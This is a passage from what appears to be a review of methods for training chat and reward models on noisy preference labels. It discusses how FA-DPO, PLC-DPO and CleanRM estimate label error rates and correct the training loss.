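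However, the method doesn't reliably identify wrong labels. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, it gave 27% of the total weight to reversal when only 5% of labels had been flipped, and 47% when 30% had been. Existing errors in UltraFeedback may explain part of the excess, but the method also gives more weight to reversal whenever a margin is below average, even if the label is right. Because the corrections are partial, they do less harm when they are wrong. Cho and colleagues warn that the margin can be misleading when the chat model and its starting model share systematic errors.

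FA-DPO and PLC-DPO both train chat models without human-checked labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, point out that noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to determine each example's error rate. If the labels favor longer answers to some kind of request, people may really prefer longer answers there, or the labels may be wrong, and the data would look the same either way.

CleanRM therefore uses a small set of checked labels. It trains reward models on labels for single answers, such as users' likes, and estimates two error rates for each answer, the chance that a good answer was marked bad and the chance that a bad one was marked good. It sets these rates so that the corrected labels resemble the checked labels on similar answers, then uses them to correct the loss. Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is right on average if the estimated rates are correct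 and the two rates for each answer add up to less than one. A developer adapting this to preference pairs would still need checked examples from each group where the recipe tends to fail, such as the one-sentence requests.
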